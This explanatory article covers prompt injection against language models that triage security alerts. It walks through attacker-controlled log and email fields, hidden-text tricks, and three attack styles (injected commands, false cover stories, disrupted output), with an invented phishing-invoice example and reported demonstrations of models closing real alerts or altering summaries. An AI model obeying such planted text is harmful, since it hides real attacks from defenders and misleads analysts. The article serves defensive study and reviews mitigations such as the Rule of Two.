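# Prompt injection against language models that triage security alerts

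## What does a language model do in a security operations centre?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. The team works from alerts, which are short automatic notices that something on the network looks suspicious. Many SOCs receive more alerts than their staff can read, and some now use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to read some of them. The model receives an alert with its evidence and classifies it as either a sign of a real attack or a false positive, which is an alert set off by harmless activity.

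Attackers write much of the evidence that a model reads when it triages security alerts, such as phishing emails, web addresses and commands typed on hijacked machines, and their wording reaches the model unchanged. Prompt injection is an attempt to change what a model does by placing text in material it reads. In alert triage the injection is indirect, meaning that the text arrives inside the evidence rather than from the analyst who runs the model. It can work because the model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text. An attacker who succeeds gets a real alert dismissed as harmless.

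### From sensor to analyst

Alerts come from many kinds of sensor. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists firewalls, cloud services, application logs, software that records activity on laptops and servers, and intrusion detection systems that inspect network traffic. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects records from these sources in one place and raises an alert when they match a rule, for instance fifty failed logins to one account within a minute.

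People then have to decide which alerts matter. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier-1 analysts triage each alert, which means they close it, investigate it further or pass it to a more senior analyst. Tier-2 analysts investigate the escalated cases in depth. Tier-3 analysts look for threats that no alert has reported, and take over when tier-2 analysts cannot resolve a case.

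Tier-1 work is mostly looking things up. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a university SOC where students staffed tier 1 and researchers took jobs as entry-level analysts. An analyst there claimed an alert, noted its addresses and times, checked the outside address against reputation services, searched for related traffic, wrote up the result, and closed the ticket or sent it upwards. Nearly every lookup meant opening another tool, and the analyst had to transfer the results between tools by hand.

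Most of this effort goes into false alarms. Rieger and colleagues partly blame oversensitive detection rules, and describe the result as alert fatigue, in which analysts see so many alerts that they respond late or overlook the real ones. Emails that employees report as phishing are a particularly bad case. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025) relays Microsoft's estimate that 90% of them are harmless and that an analyst may need up to 30 minutes to establish this for a single message.

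Estimates of how many alerts go unexamined vary, and the companies that pay for the surveys tend to sell products meant to solve the problem. Crogl, a vendor of AI for security operations, commissioned a survey from the Ponemon Institute. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation surveyed had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Prophet Security, which also sells AI for SOCs, had the research firm ViB survey 250 professionals. IT-Online (2026) reported that they left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and that 60% of them recalled an uninvestigated alert that later became a material incident. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and a mean close to 1,000, because the largest environments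 raise the mean.

"Investigate" can hardly mean the same thing in the two surveys. Seven people who get through 37% of 4,330 alerts in an eight-hour day handle about 230 each, which leaves roughly two minutes per alert. Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. The exact share of neglected alerts is therefore unreliable. The finding that a substantial share gets no look at all is more believable, since both surveys reported it and staffing levels make it hard to avoid.

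### One reported email

Suppose a clerk receives a suspicious email about an unpaid invoice and reports it in Outlook. If the organisation uses Microsoft's triage agent, the report raises an alert and the agent starts without waiting for an analyst. According to Microsoft Tech Community, a language model classifies the message as phishing or normal email, the system adds threat intelligence, and the agent writes a verdict with an explanation before it escalates or resolves the case. Vendors publish little about how these steps work internally (Rieger and colleagues call most commercial products black boxes), so the finer detail has to come from other vendors' manuals and from research systems.

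Collection comes first. The system fetches the message itself: sender, subject, body, links, attachments and the technical headers that record its route.

Then it looks for context that the email cannot supply, such as whether the company has received email from this domain before and whether anyone else has reported the link. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, Google's agent retrieves the dates on which an address or file first and last appeared in the customer's environment, and checks domains and files against Google's threat intelligence and VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security engines. If the clerk has clicked the link, the SOC also needs to know which machine is at risk. For a real alert about traffic to a known malicious domain, the agent that Banstola and colleagues built found the internal address in the network logs, matched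 it to a device through the records of the server that assigns addresses, and found the device's owner in the company directory.

Ordinary program code then assembles the prompt, the text that the model will read, by joining the SOC's standing instructions to the evidence. Banstola and colleagues instruct their model to inspect the content of the traffic, avoid relying too heavily on VirusTotal and question whether the alert's name fits what happened. The evidence comes after the instructions, and in the clerk's case it includes the body of the suspicious email, word for word or shortened. Many newer systems repeat a cycle in which the model requests another lookup and the code runs it, then adds the result to the prompt for the next round.

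The verdict usually consists of a label, a confidence level and a paragraph of reasons. In at least one research system, the confidence level is text that the model generates, not a measurement. If the verdict is "false positive" and the system is allowed to close alerts, the clerk's report leaves the queue immediately. If the verdict is "phishing", the case stays open and an analyst takes it up.

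### Advising, closing, acting

The harm a mistaken verdict can do depends on the authority that the SOC has given the model. A model that only advises attaches its opinion to the alert, and a person decides, though they may not review it carefully. A model that closes alerts can dismiss one that a real attack raised (a wrongful closure) without anyone having looked at it. Some models also block accounts, isolate machines from the network or delete messages, so their errors can lock out legitimate staff as well as let attackers through.

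Google's agent is an adviser by default. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and suggested next steps, typically in about 60 seconds. However, it ends an investigation on its own if it initially assesses the alert as low risk, so the analyst gets a verdict based on less evidence. In June, Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) announced in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that the agent was generally available and had investigated over 5 million alerts, a count that comes from Google alone. They also say it helps automate alert closure and remediation, and a companion feature for containing attacks was then in preview, so customers can evidently automate actions based on the agent's advice.

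CrowdStrike, another large security vendor, sets a similar limit for *Charlotte AI*. According to the product page, its prebuilt agents provide only information, summaries and recommendations by default. The customer's security team can configure actions to run automatically or only after a person approves them. CrowdStrike also advertises decision accuracy above 98% on the page, which a footnote defines as agreement with the company's own expert analysts. This figure does not show how many of the disagreements are missed attacks and how many are false alarms.

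Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, an extension of its earlier Phishing Triage Agent, runs whenever a relevant alert appears. According to Microsoft, the agent classifies false alarms as false positives and resolves them, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds malicious activity. To do this, it needs permission to manage alerts and, for phishing alerts, to read the content of emails. Triage of reported emails is generally available, while triage of cloud and identity alerts is still in preview. The agent records its reasons for every verdict and tags the incidents it has handled, so analysts can review the closed ones if they have time.

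Dropzone AI's *Google Security Operations Autonomous Investigation at Machine Speed* gives an example of a model that acts. Customers can configure the company's product to disable a user account that an attacker has just created, and then to escalate the case with its documentation.

How much autonomy the model has depends more on the SOC's settings than on the product. One SOC may use a model to advise analysts, while another with the same licence lets the same model close alerts.

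Surveys of adoption disagree about as much as surveys of workload do. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) drew on 444 practitioners and found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of SOCs, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Dataminr was one of the survey's sponsors, according to its own *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026). In Prophet's survey, 40% already used AI in day-to-day SOC work and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Techzine reported a figure of 95% from a survey by Vectra AI, also a vendor, which counted teams that use AI agents or assistants "to some extent". Differences between the questions explain most of the spread, and the figures for settled, routine use are close, at 36% and 40%. The most useful figure would be the share of SOCs using language models that close alerts on their own, but none of these surveys gives it. Infosecurity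 Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* breaks down the SANS results by where the tools come from, giving 38% for vendors' tools without customisation, 31% for customised tools and 20% for tools that SOCs build themselves.

### Accuracy when nobody interferes

To judge what an attacker's text does to a triage model, one needs to know how the model performs without it. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) reports a small test that used two half-hours of logs from one web server in a research dataset. During one half-hour, an attacker probed the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. During the other, nothing hostile happened, according to the dataset's labels. The researchers invented an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and had four models label it malicious, benign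 or uncertain, 100 times per model for each half-hour.

In the baseline condition, the model saw the alert and a statistical overview with event counts, the most frequent detection signatures and the busiest addresses. None of the 400 runs on the attack produced a "malicious" verdict. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models mistook the attack for benign activity, but most of the verdicts in their table are "uncertain", including 100 from GPT-5-mini, 99 from Claude 3 Haiku and 65 from Qwen3. Only Gemma 3 called everything benign, whether or not there was an attack. The difference is important for a SOC because an uncertain alert still goes to a person.

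The full workflow calls the same model three times. In the first call, the model chooses up to four prepared database queries and a keyword search over the login records, and may write one additional query. Program code checks and runs these. The second call summarises the results, and the third reads only that summary and either gives the verdict or requests one more round. With this workflow, the models flagged the attack in 93% of runs on average.

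| Model | Attack flagged, overview only | Attack flagged, with queries | Attack called benign, with queries | Harmless period cleared, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 3% | 85% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 4% | 52% |

GPT-5-mini never missed the attack, but it returned "uncertain" in all 100 runs on the harmless half-hour. If a SOC deployed it in this form, analysts would still have to close every harmless case themselves. Overall, only 2 of the 400 harmless runs produced a "malicious" verdict.

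I would be a mistake to take 93% for a detection rate.

The test repeats one attack 100 times, so it measures how consistently each model handles that case rather than how many kinds of attack it would catch. The case was also easy, because the researchers told the model to look for repeated login failures, and the key evidence in the logs was 286 failed logins for a single user.

Rieger and colleagues tested a more varied set of 178 alerts from a simulated lab network, 104 of which were real threats. They gave eight general-purpose models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the research institute Ai2, a minimal prompt with no worked examples. GPT-4o caught 98 of the 104 threats but also flagged over 70% of the harmless alerts, so it would spare an analyst less than a third of the unnecessary work. GPT-4.1 flagged only 30% of the harmless alerts but missed 31 threats, which it would have closed without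 any attacker's help if it had been allowed to close alerts. A linear support vector machine, a much simpler statistical classifier, best balanced catching threats with avoiding false alarms, although it had the advantage of training on labelled alerts from the same set. Newer models may well do better, but the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms will remain.

The agent saves time, but the size of the saving is uncertain. Banstola and colleagues processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with their agent, and report a saving of about 40%, though their published times give 36%. The saving also depended heavily on which method went first. The agent saved 56% on the four tickets that the researchers had already solved by hand, but 4% on the four where it went first. The researchers acknowledge that they built the tool they were timing.

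One of their tickets shows how a triage model can go wrong without anyone trying to deceive it. The alert reported a possible database attack that used a function called REVERSE. The agent relied on the alert's name and the outside address's bad reputation, declared the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. An analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an image. The image's file name contained "Reverse(1)", and this had set off the alert. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

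None of these researchers planted text for the model to find. Eilertsen and colleagues name prompt injection as an unaddressed weakness, and their results make it more pressing. Their models improved from 0% to 93% because the queries supplied details from the logs, and a web server's logs include page addresses and user names that any visitor can choose.

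## How can text inside an alert change the verdict?

Anyone who tries to log in to a web server can enter an English sentence as the user name, and the triage model may later read it in the log along with everything else in its prompt. The software around the model has no rule that determines in advance whether the sentence is treated as evidence or as an instruction.

### One stream of tokens

Language models read tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted into numbers. The SOC's standing instructions and the phishing email both become tokens in one sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it and repeats until the answer is complete. Every token in the prompt can affect this calculation. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that this procedure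 doesn't distinguish between data and instructions.

Databases have a similar weakness, but developers have a reliable fix for it. Suppose a login page builds its query by pasting the visitor's user name into a line of SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a name that closes the quotation and continues with a command, which the database then runs. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the finished command, which has a blank in it, separate from the value that fills the blank. The database interprets the command without looking at the value, so it can only search for the value or store it. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard guide for developers, notes that all the SQL code stays within the application.

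Language models have no separate input field whose contents are always treated as data. The nearest substitute is for the SOC's software to put markers, called delimiters, before and after the email and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers are just more tokens to the model, so an attacker can imitate the closing marker and follow it with text that seems to come from the SOC. Even if the imitation is poor, the model still reads the text between the real markers and may act on it. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, called this defence very easy to defeat.

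Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) add in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that SQL injection has a predictable outcome, whereas a model may follow an injected instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. This means an attacker can't count on any single attempt, and a SOC learns little from seeing an attack fail once.

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where the system's instructions, the user's message and a tool's output begin. These markers look like a sturdier boundary because the tokenizer gives many of them reserved numbers that ordinary words never receive. An attacker can still type a marker's characters into an email. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that common software for running models turns those characters into the genuine reserved number, but that the operator can have the tokenizer break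 them into ordinary fragments instead. On three of four families of open models, this lowered the success rate of forged-marker attacks on AI agents by 39 to 66 percentage points.

On the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 8 points, because the model still recognised the forged marker from its text. The standard setting also leaves intact the markers that enclose tool output for 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A triage agent's lookup results would appear between those markers. The setting therefore gives only partial protection, and an attacker can also do without forged markers.

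Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why text inside an alert can change the verdict. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role, and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which markers surrounded a token. Since the text was the same each time, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then wrapped messages from real users in the markers for tool output. If the markers governed how the model represents a text, the classifier should have reported tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave user text a probability of 76% to 88% and tool output at most 20%.

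The style of the text had outweighed its label. Simply stating that the next passage came from the user had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues grouped 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file by how strongly the injected command registered as user text. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. They tested only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and stealing a file is a different task from triage, so these percentages should not be applied to triage models. The mechanism plausibly does apply, since a triage model also depends on labels to tell its instructions from its evidence.

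Even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data, false data could still mislead it. Similarly, a parameterised query stops a customer's input from running as a database command, but it doesn't stop the database from storing a false address. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, distinguishes these two failures in models that analyse suspicious programs. Such a model may follow instructions in the attacker's text, or it may correctly treat the text as data but rely on false claims in it.

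### How attackers get text into an alert

An attacker who wants to mislead a model that reads company documents must first get a document into the right collection. In a SOC, the attacker can skip this step. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) observe in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the SOC records hostile traffic by design, and that a single web request can carry both an attempted break-in and the text meant to get it dismissed.

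Injected text may reach a model even when a firewall blocks the request carrying it. In August 2026, SC Media reported on a technique in which the security company Tenet put injected text in a web request's browser identifier (the line containing the browser's name and version). The firewall blocked the request but recorded the identifier in its log. The agents Tenet deceived were fixing errors rather than triaging alerts, but many SOCs collect the same firewall logs.

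The table sets out the main attacker-controlled fields.

| Field | How the attacker writes to it | What a person sees without opening the raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Email headers | Sends the message | Sender, subject and date |
| Hidden HTML in an email or web page | Writes the message or builds the page | Nothing |
| Page title, metadata and comments | Builds the page | At most the title, on the browser tab |
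| URL | Registers a domain and chooses the rest of the address | The address, for anyone who checks it |
| Browser identifier | Sends a web request | Nothing |
| DNS name | Makes a machine look up a domain of the attacker's choosing | Nothing |
| Attempted username | Tries to log in | Nothing |
| Command line | Runs a command on a hijacked machine | Usually nothing |
| File name | Names an attachment or download | The name, sometimes cut short |
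| Strings in a program | Writes the program | Usually nothing |

Pandey and Bhujang list most of the log fields. The web page entries are based on *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026), a study of models that detect phishing sites. The best available source for file metadata is a vendor's explainer, ManageEngine's *AI prompt injection attacks*. However, the false alarm at the university SOC, set off by an image called "Reverse(1)", shows that file names end up in alerts.

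Attackers usually have enough room for their text. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security provider LevelBlue, describes how one of the company's consultants tried to hide text in a failed Windows login. The documentation he found gave a limit of 20 characters for the user name. He submitted 120 characters as the user name and another 120 as the domain, and Windows recorded all 240. Microsoft told him that this did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix.

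However, text in a log does not always reach the model. A SIEM may shorten a field or convert it to a standard format, and many tools pass on only the records that seem relevant to the analyst's question. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports tests of one such log summariser. In one test, the tool searched 50 log entries, one of which contained injected text worded like a security event. The search never selected that entry, so the injected text did not reach the model and the attack failed. The attack worked best when there were only ten entries. This is a problem for defenders, because analysts create similarly small sets when they narrow a search to a few suspicious events.

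The fields that carry text all the way through a real SOC's systems therefore have to be identified by measurement. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM and tested whether text in each one reaches and steers the agents that read from the SIEM. SOCs could use that list, but only the abstract appears to be public, and it names no fields and gives no results.

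### Text that people do not see

A phishing email that carries a prompt injection must deceive both the recipient and the model. The model has to read the injected text, but the recipient must not notice anything odd. Koide and colleagues call this difference between what the model reads and what the person sees "perceptual asymmetry". HTML, the code behind web pages and most formatted emails, gives attackers many ways to exploit it. They can match the text colour to the background, make the type too small to read, or mark a passage as hidden so that the browser doesn't display it. Brodt and colleagues also describe Unicode characters that many applications don't display but models can still interpret.

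A program that prepares an email for a model often extracts the words and discards the formatting, so white text on a white background reaches the model looking like the rest of the email. An analyst who opens the original to check the verdict won't see the hidden text, just as the recipient didn't, unless they inspect the source code.

Models that also look at a screenshot of the page are still vulnerable to injected text. In tests by Koide and colleagues, injected text generally worked better in the invisible parts of a page than on its visible surface, but the models with the best vision could also read faint lettering that a person would miss. Better vision helps a model recognise a fake login page, but it also lets attackers inject text through the screenshot.

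Injected text in logs is usually in plain view, but analysts can miss it because there is so much to read. An analyst with a few minutes per alert may read the model's summary and skip the raw record, particularly when the record is a long command full of code. Nakajima, in slides for Black Hat Asia 2026, relays a report from the security company Sygnia that comments inside a PowerShell command had manipulated the summary an AI tool gave to analysts. PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, skips comments when it runs a command, but they were still part of the summarising model's input.

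### One email, three injections

Text injected into an alert can affect a triage model's verdict in three ways. An injected command tells the model what verdict to return. A cover story gives a false explanation that makes suspicious evidence look harmless. Disruption prevents the model from returning a usable verdict. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) separates hidden commands from misleading context in much the same way, and Koide and colleagues add several forms of disruption. Some texts belong to two groups. For example, a forged note from a SOC administrator saying that an entry is on an approved list and should be marked harmless is both a cover story and an injected command.

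This example returns to the clerk's email about the unpaid invoice, with some invented details. The sender's domain is four days old, nobody at the company has received email from it before, and the link leads to an imitation of the company's sign-in page. The surrounding program requires the model's verdict in a fixed format and automatically closes alerts the model labels as false positives. Without injected text, the model labels this email phishing and an analyst takes the case.

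In the first version, the attacker adds a sentence in white letters below the signature, telling any automated system that reads the message to record the email as harmless. The model receives the SOC's instructions, the headers, the lookup results with the age of the domain, and then the body, where the white sentence appears as ordinary text after the signature. If the model complies, it returns "false positive" with high confidence and a supporting reason, perhaps that the invoice is routine, and the program closes the alert. If the program also notifies the clerk who reported the message, the SOC has in effect told the clerk that the link is safe. The attacker risks detection, because invoices don't normally contain instructions to automated systems, and a model that recognises the instruction has one more reason to classify the email as phishing.

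In the second version, the text hidden in the same place is a short explanation rather than an order. It says that the email is part of the company's autumn phishing exercise, that the IT department has approved it, and that a contractor registered the domain this week for the purpose. The attacker has to hide this text too, because a clerk who read it would be unlikely to sign in. The lookup results are the same as before, but a new domain, an unknown sender and a copied sign-in page are also what one would expect of an exercise. The model returns "false positive" and cites all three facts accurately, and the program closes the alert.

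An analyst reviewing this case later would find a sensible argument that rests on one unverified paragraph. *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, by Wilson of Microsoft, describes the same problem in a triage agent built for testing. Wilson altered one piece of evidence per trial and found that a single attacker-controlled field can change the verdict while the reasoning stays coherent. The abstract gives no figures.

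The attacker can also make one claim look like several. If the story about the exercise appears in the email's headers, in its body and on the linked page, the model may treat these as three sources that agree, even though the attacker wrote all of them. Santos-Grueiro found a similar problem in the analysis of suspicious programs, where different tools display the same planted string and each display looks like a separate finding. When he combined the output of three tools, a check that counted each record separately accepted all 32 false claims in his test, while a check that first grouped records by origin accepted none.

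In the third version, the attacker disrupts the model's reply rather than its judgement. The hidden text might contain a request so objectionable that the model refuses to continue, or set a task so long that the model reaches its token limit before it gives a verdict. It might also ask for the answer in a different format, so that the program cannot read the reply even though the model recognises the phishing. Koide and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the explanation still mentioned signs of phishing but the structured output was useless.

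The queue's next step depends on how someone configured its error handling, quite possibly without attackers in mind. If unreadable replies go to an analyst, the attacker gains at most a delay. If the program retries a few times and then drops the alert or files it as low priority, the result is as good for the attacker as a wrongful closure. Koide and colleagues count every reply other than a valid "phishing" verdict as a successful attack. That is reasonable for a system that runs without people, but it overstates the danger to a SOC that sends all failures to an analyst. An attacker can still send such a SOC hundreds of these emails, giving analysts back the work the model was supposed to take off them.

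### Summaries that mislead without a false verdict

Some SOCs ask the model for a summary instead of a label, so an attacker can also influence which events it mentions and how serious it makes them sound. Pandey and Bhujang tested a text that imitated the end of the log and added a forged finding that the activity was harmless. With no defences in place, they counted no explicit "benign" labels in the summaries, yet 96% of the summaries accepted the forged finding, left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. That count may cover only formal labels, because the one summary they quote describes the entry as classified benign. Either way, software that scans summaries for a false verdict would miss most of the affected ones.

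Text inside an alert can mislead an analyst by changing a single fact in the model's summary. In LevelBlue's first demonstration, a browser identifier contained instructions to replace the attacker's network address with another one and not to mention the change. The summary was otherwise accurate. An analyst who acted on it would have blocked or investigated the wrong address while the attacker carried on. In the demonstration with the failed Windows login, the summary named a payroll computer as the source and so recommended a closer look at that computer. LevelBlue shows one response for each attack, from unnamed models given a two-sentence prompt, so the demonstrations establish that this can happen but not how often it does.

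Injected text can misdirect an analyst even when the alert stays open. The Emerging Evaluations Project, which used five small open models, planted an instruction to report the incident to an email address that the attacker controlled. Some of the resulting summaries correctly warned of a critical anomaly and urged immediate action, but gave the attacker's address as the place to report it.

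## Why do security tools combine hostile input with high privilege?

Alert triage requires both hostile input and high privilege. A triage model has to read what attackers wrote, it needs private information to judge what it reads, and its verdict has to change what happens to an alert. A SOC could prevent every injection by keeping attackers' text away from the model, or make injections harmless by ignoring the model's verdicts, but either measure would make the model useless.

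### What a SOC would lose by dropping each requirement

Models seem to need text that an attacker could have written to triage alerts well. The models that Eilertsen and colleagues tested never flagged the attack when they had little more than counts, dates and the names of the rules that raised the alert, but they usually did once they could query the logs. The fuller workflow also let each model work in several steps, so the extra text may not account for the whole gain. The false alarm at the university SOC suggests that such text matters, because the agent corrected its verdict only after an analyst told it to look at the traffic. The need is clearer for phishing, where an email's wording and links are most of the evidence.

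A triage model needs private context about a company to judge its alerts. For example, a remote-control program on a payroll computer is an emergency unless the IT department installed it, which the model can check only in internal records. Vendors therefore connect triage tools to those records. Help Net Security's *Graylog advances explainable AI and automated workflows for faster threat detection* (2026) describes an example from Graylog, which sells a SIEM. In it, a triage agent combines Graylog's alerts with data from the system that manages staff logins and from the software that monitors laptops and servers. The agent also starts containment automatically.

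Taking internal records away from the model would protect them from theft but make the model easier to deceive, because those records are often the only evidence that can contradict a cover story. In the clerk's case, the IT department's schedule would show there was no phishing exercise that week.

If analysts read every alert in the same order and with the same care whatever the model answers, a wrong answer does no harm, but the model adds cost without saving work. Closing alerts automatically saves work, and so does sorting the queue. Graylog advertises an engine that brings the most important threats to the surface and suppresses the rest. If analysts get through only 37% of the queue, the average in Crogl's survey, they probably never open an alert that the model moves to the bottom.

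A SOC can shorten the fields the model reads, limit which records it may query, or require a person to close some alerts. But the model wouldn't save analysts much work if it could read no attacker-controlled text, query no records, or close no alerts.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The same problem affects AI agents in general. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant text that makes an agent with all three look up confidential data and send it out. A web request, an image loaded from the attacker's server or a link the user clicks is enough to send the data, because the URL can carry it.

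A triage model necessarily has access to private data and untrusted content, so it has the full trifecta if it can also send data to outsiders. An agent that opens suspicious links to inspect the pages sends requests to attackers' servers, and injected text could try to make it add confidential details to the URL. An agent that can query only an internal database, and whose answers contain no live links or images, cannot send data out this way. Checking for the trifecta would not flag this agent, even though injected text could still lead it to close a real alert.

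Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed a broader rule from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

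Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, an account or a ticket. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, which could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, working without sensitive data, or getting a person's approval before sending a draft to a new recipient. A SOC can't restrict its model to trusted senders, because suspicious senders are the reason for the alert. Without private data, the model can judge alerts only as an outsider would. The remaining option is to limit what the model may change, and those limits depend on how much authority the SOC has granted it.

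| The model's authority | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What a successful injection can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Complete only if lookups, links or images reach the outside | Satisfied if nothing reaches the outside | Mislead the analyst who decides |
| Closes alerts | Same as for an adviser | All three properties, so closures need supervision | Hide a real attack from every analyst |
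| Acts on accounts, machines or messages | Same as for an adviser, unless the extra tools open a channel | All three properties, so actions need supervision | Hide an attack, lock out staff or delete messages |

The Rule of Two covers closing an alert because it includes changes of state, which the trifecta leaves out. But if a person must approve every closure, the SOC gets back much of the work it bought the model to avoid. Meta concedes that the rule will fit some agents badly, including background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Triage of reported emails seems to be a good example.

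The rule also leaves advisers more exposed than the table suggests. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. That ranking makes sense for an email assistant, because a wrong summary is usually less harmful than a stolen inbox. But in triage, the agent's response is its verdict on the alert, and the attacker may only want to make that verdict false.

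Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as safe, provided the agent had no access to private data. Willison also objected that this combination can still cause harm, in a comment posted as simonw (2025) in the discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, and Meta reworded the diagram. A triage tool that reads one email, has no information about the company and can only close the alert has this combination.

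### The confused deputy

A triage model may have permission to close a company's alerts. An outside attacker who lacks that permission can inject text to try to make the model use it on their behalf. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's original example, published in 1988, was a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

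The usual remedy is to check whose request the program is carrying out before it uses its own authority. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies, because nothing in the model reliably connects a request to the person who made it. Access controls alone don't solve this, because a deceived agent that closes an alert is using its own account and a permission the SOC deliberately gave it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

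In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, he writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, to beware of products that claim to stop them, and to consider whether a language model is the right tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases, mostly without protection.

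This is a judgement from December 2025, not a proof. It rests on how models process text rather than on the failures of a particular model, so better models alone wouldn't refute it. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models, but is a little more hopeful, presenting the Rule of Two as a measure to use until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. For triage, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because a model that never obeyed an injected command could still accept a false explanation.

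David C also relays a design rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's privileges. No SOC lets strangers close alerts or look up who uses which computer, so the rule, applied strictly, would forbid automated triage as vendors now sell it.

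A looser reading keeps the model but gives the authority to fixed rules that limit what its verdict can cause. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business AWS take a similar view. They regard prompt instructions as suggestions, and refusing every action by default as the real control.

### Is read-only triage low-risk?

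A SOC manager might object that these risks apply only to agents with dangerous tools. On this view, a model that only reads and labels alerts can't disable an account or delete a message, so the worst it can do is mislabel an alert, as analysts sometimes do.

The objection is largely right about one kind of harm, in which an attacker hijacks the tool to leak data or disrupt systems. Removing the tool's response powers prevents the disruption. A read-only model can still leak the private data it has access to, but a SOC can block those leaks by closing the model's channels to the outside. With both precautions, a hijacked model can do little harm of this kind.

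Neither precaution helps when an intruder uses the model to hide an attack, because the model only needs to be able to dismiss an alert. Every useful triage tool can do this in some form, whether by closing a ticket, placing it low in the queue, or writing a summary that leads a busy analyst to move on. An intruder who has escaped notice doesn't need the SOC's model to steal files or disable accounts, because they can do it themselves.

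A wrongly closed alert is also harder to discover afterwards than a visible action. If a hijacked agent disables the finance director's account, the director will report it. If it closes an alert about a real attack, the closure looks like the correct ones, and there will be many of those if Microsoft is right that 90% of reported emails are harmless.

A better defence of read-only triage is that SOCs already leave many alerts unread, so wrongly closing an alert does harm only if an analyst would otherwise have read it. But an attacker gains less from alerts missed by chance than from alerts they can cause to be missed. Suppose an attack raises five alerts and analysts pick 37% of all alerts at random. The probability that they miss all five is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%. An attacker who can put the same persuasive text in all five may do much better, because text that deceives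 the model once is likely to do so again. These figures are only an illustration, since analysts look at severe alerts first and models don't respond consistently. If injections rarely succeed, a model that reads every alert could still catch more attacks than an overworked team without one.

A read-only tool can also affect systems it cannot access. The Emerging Evaluations Project points out that summaries often feed dashboards, ticketing systems and escalation workflows. If one of these systems acts on a summary automatically, the summarising model influences that action, whatever its own permissions are.

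### Older security tools with similar problems

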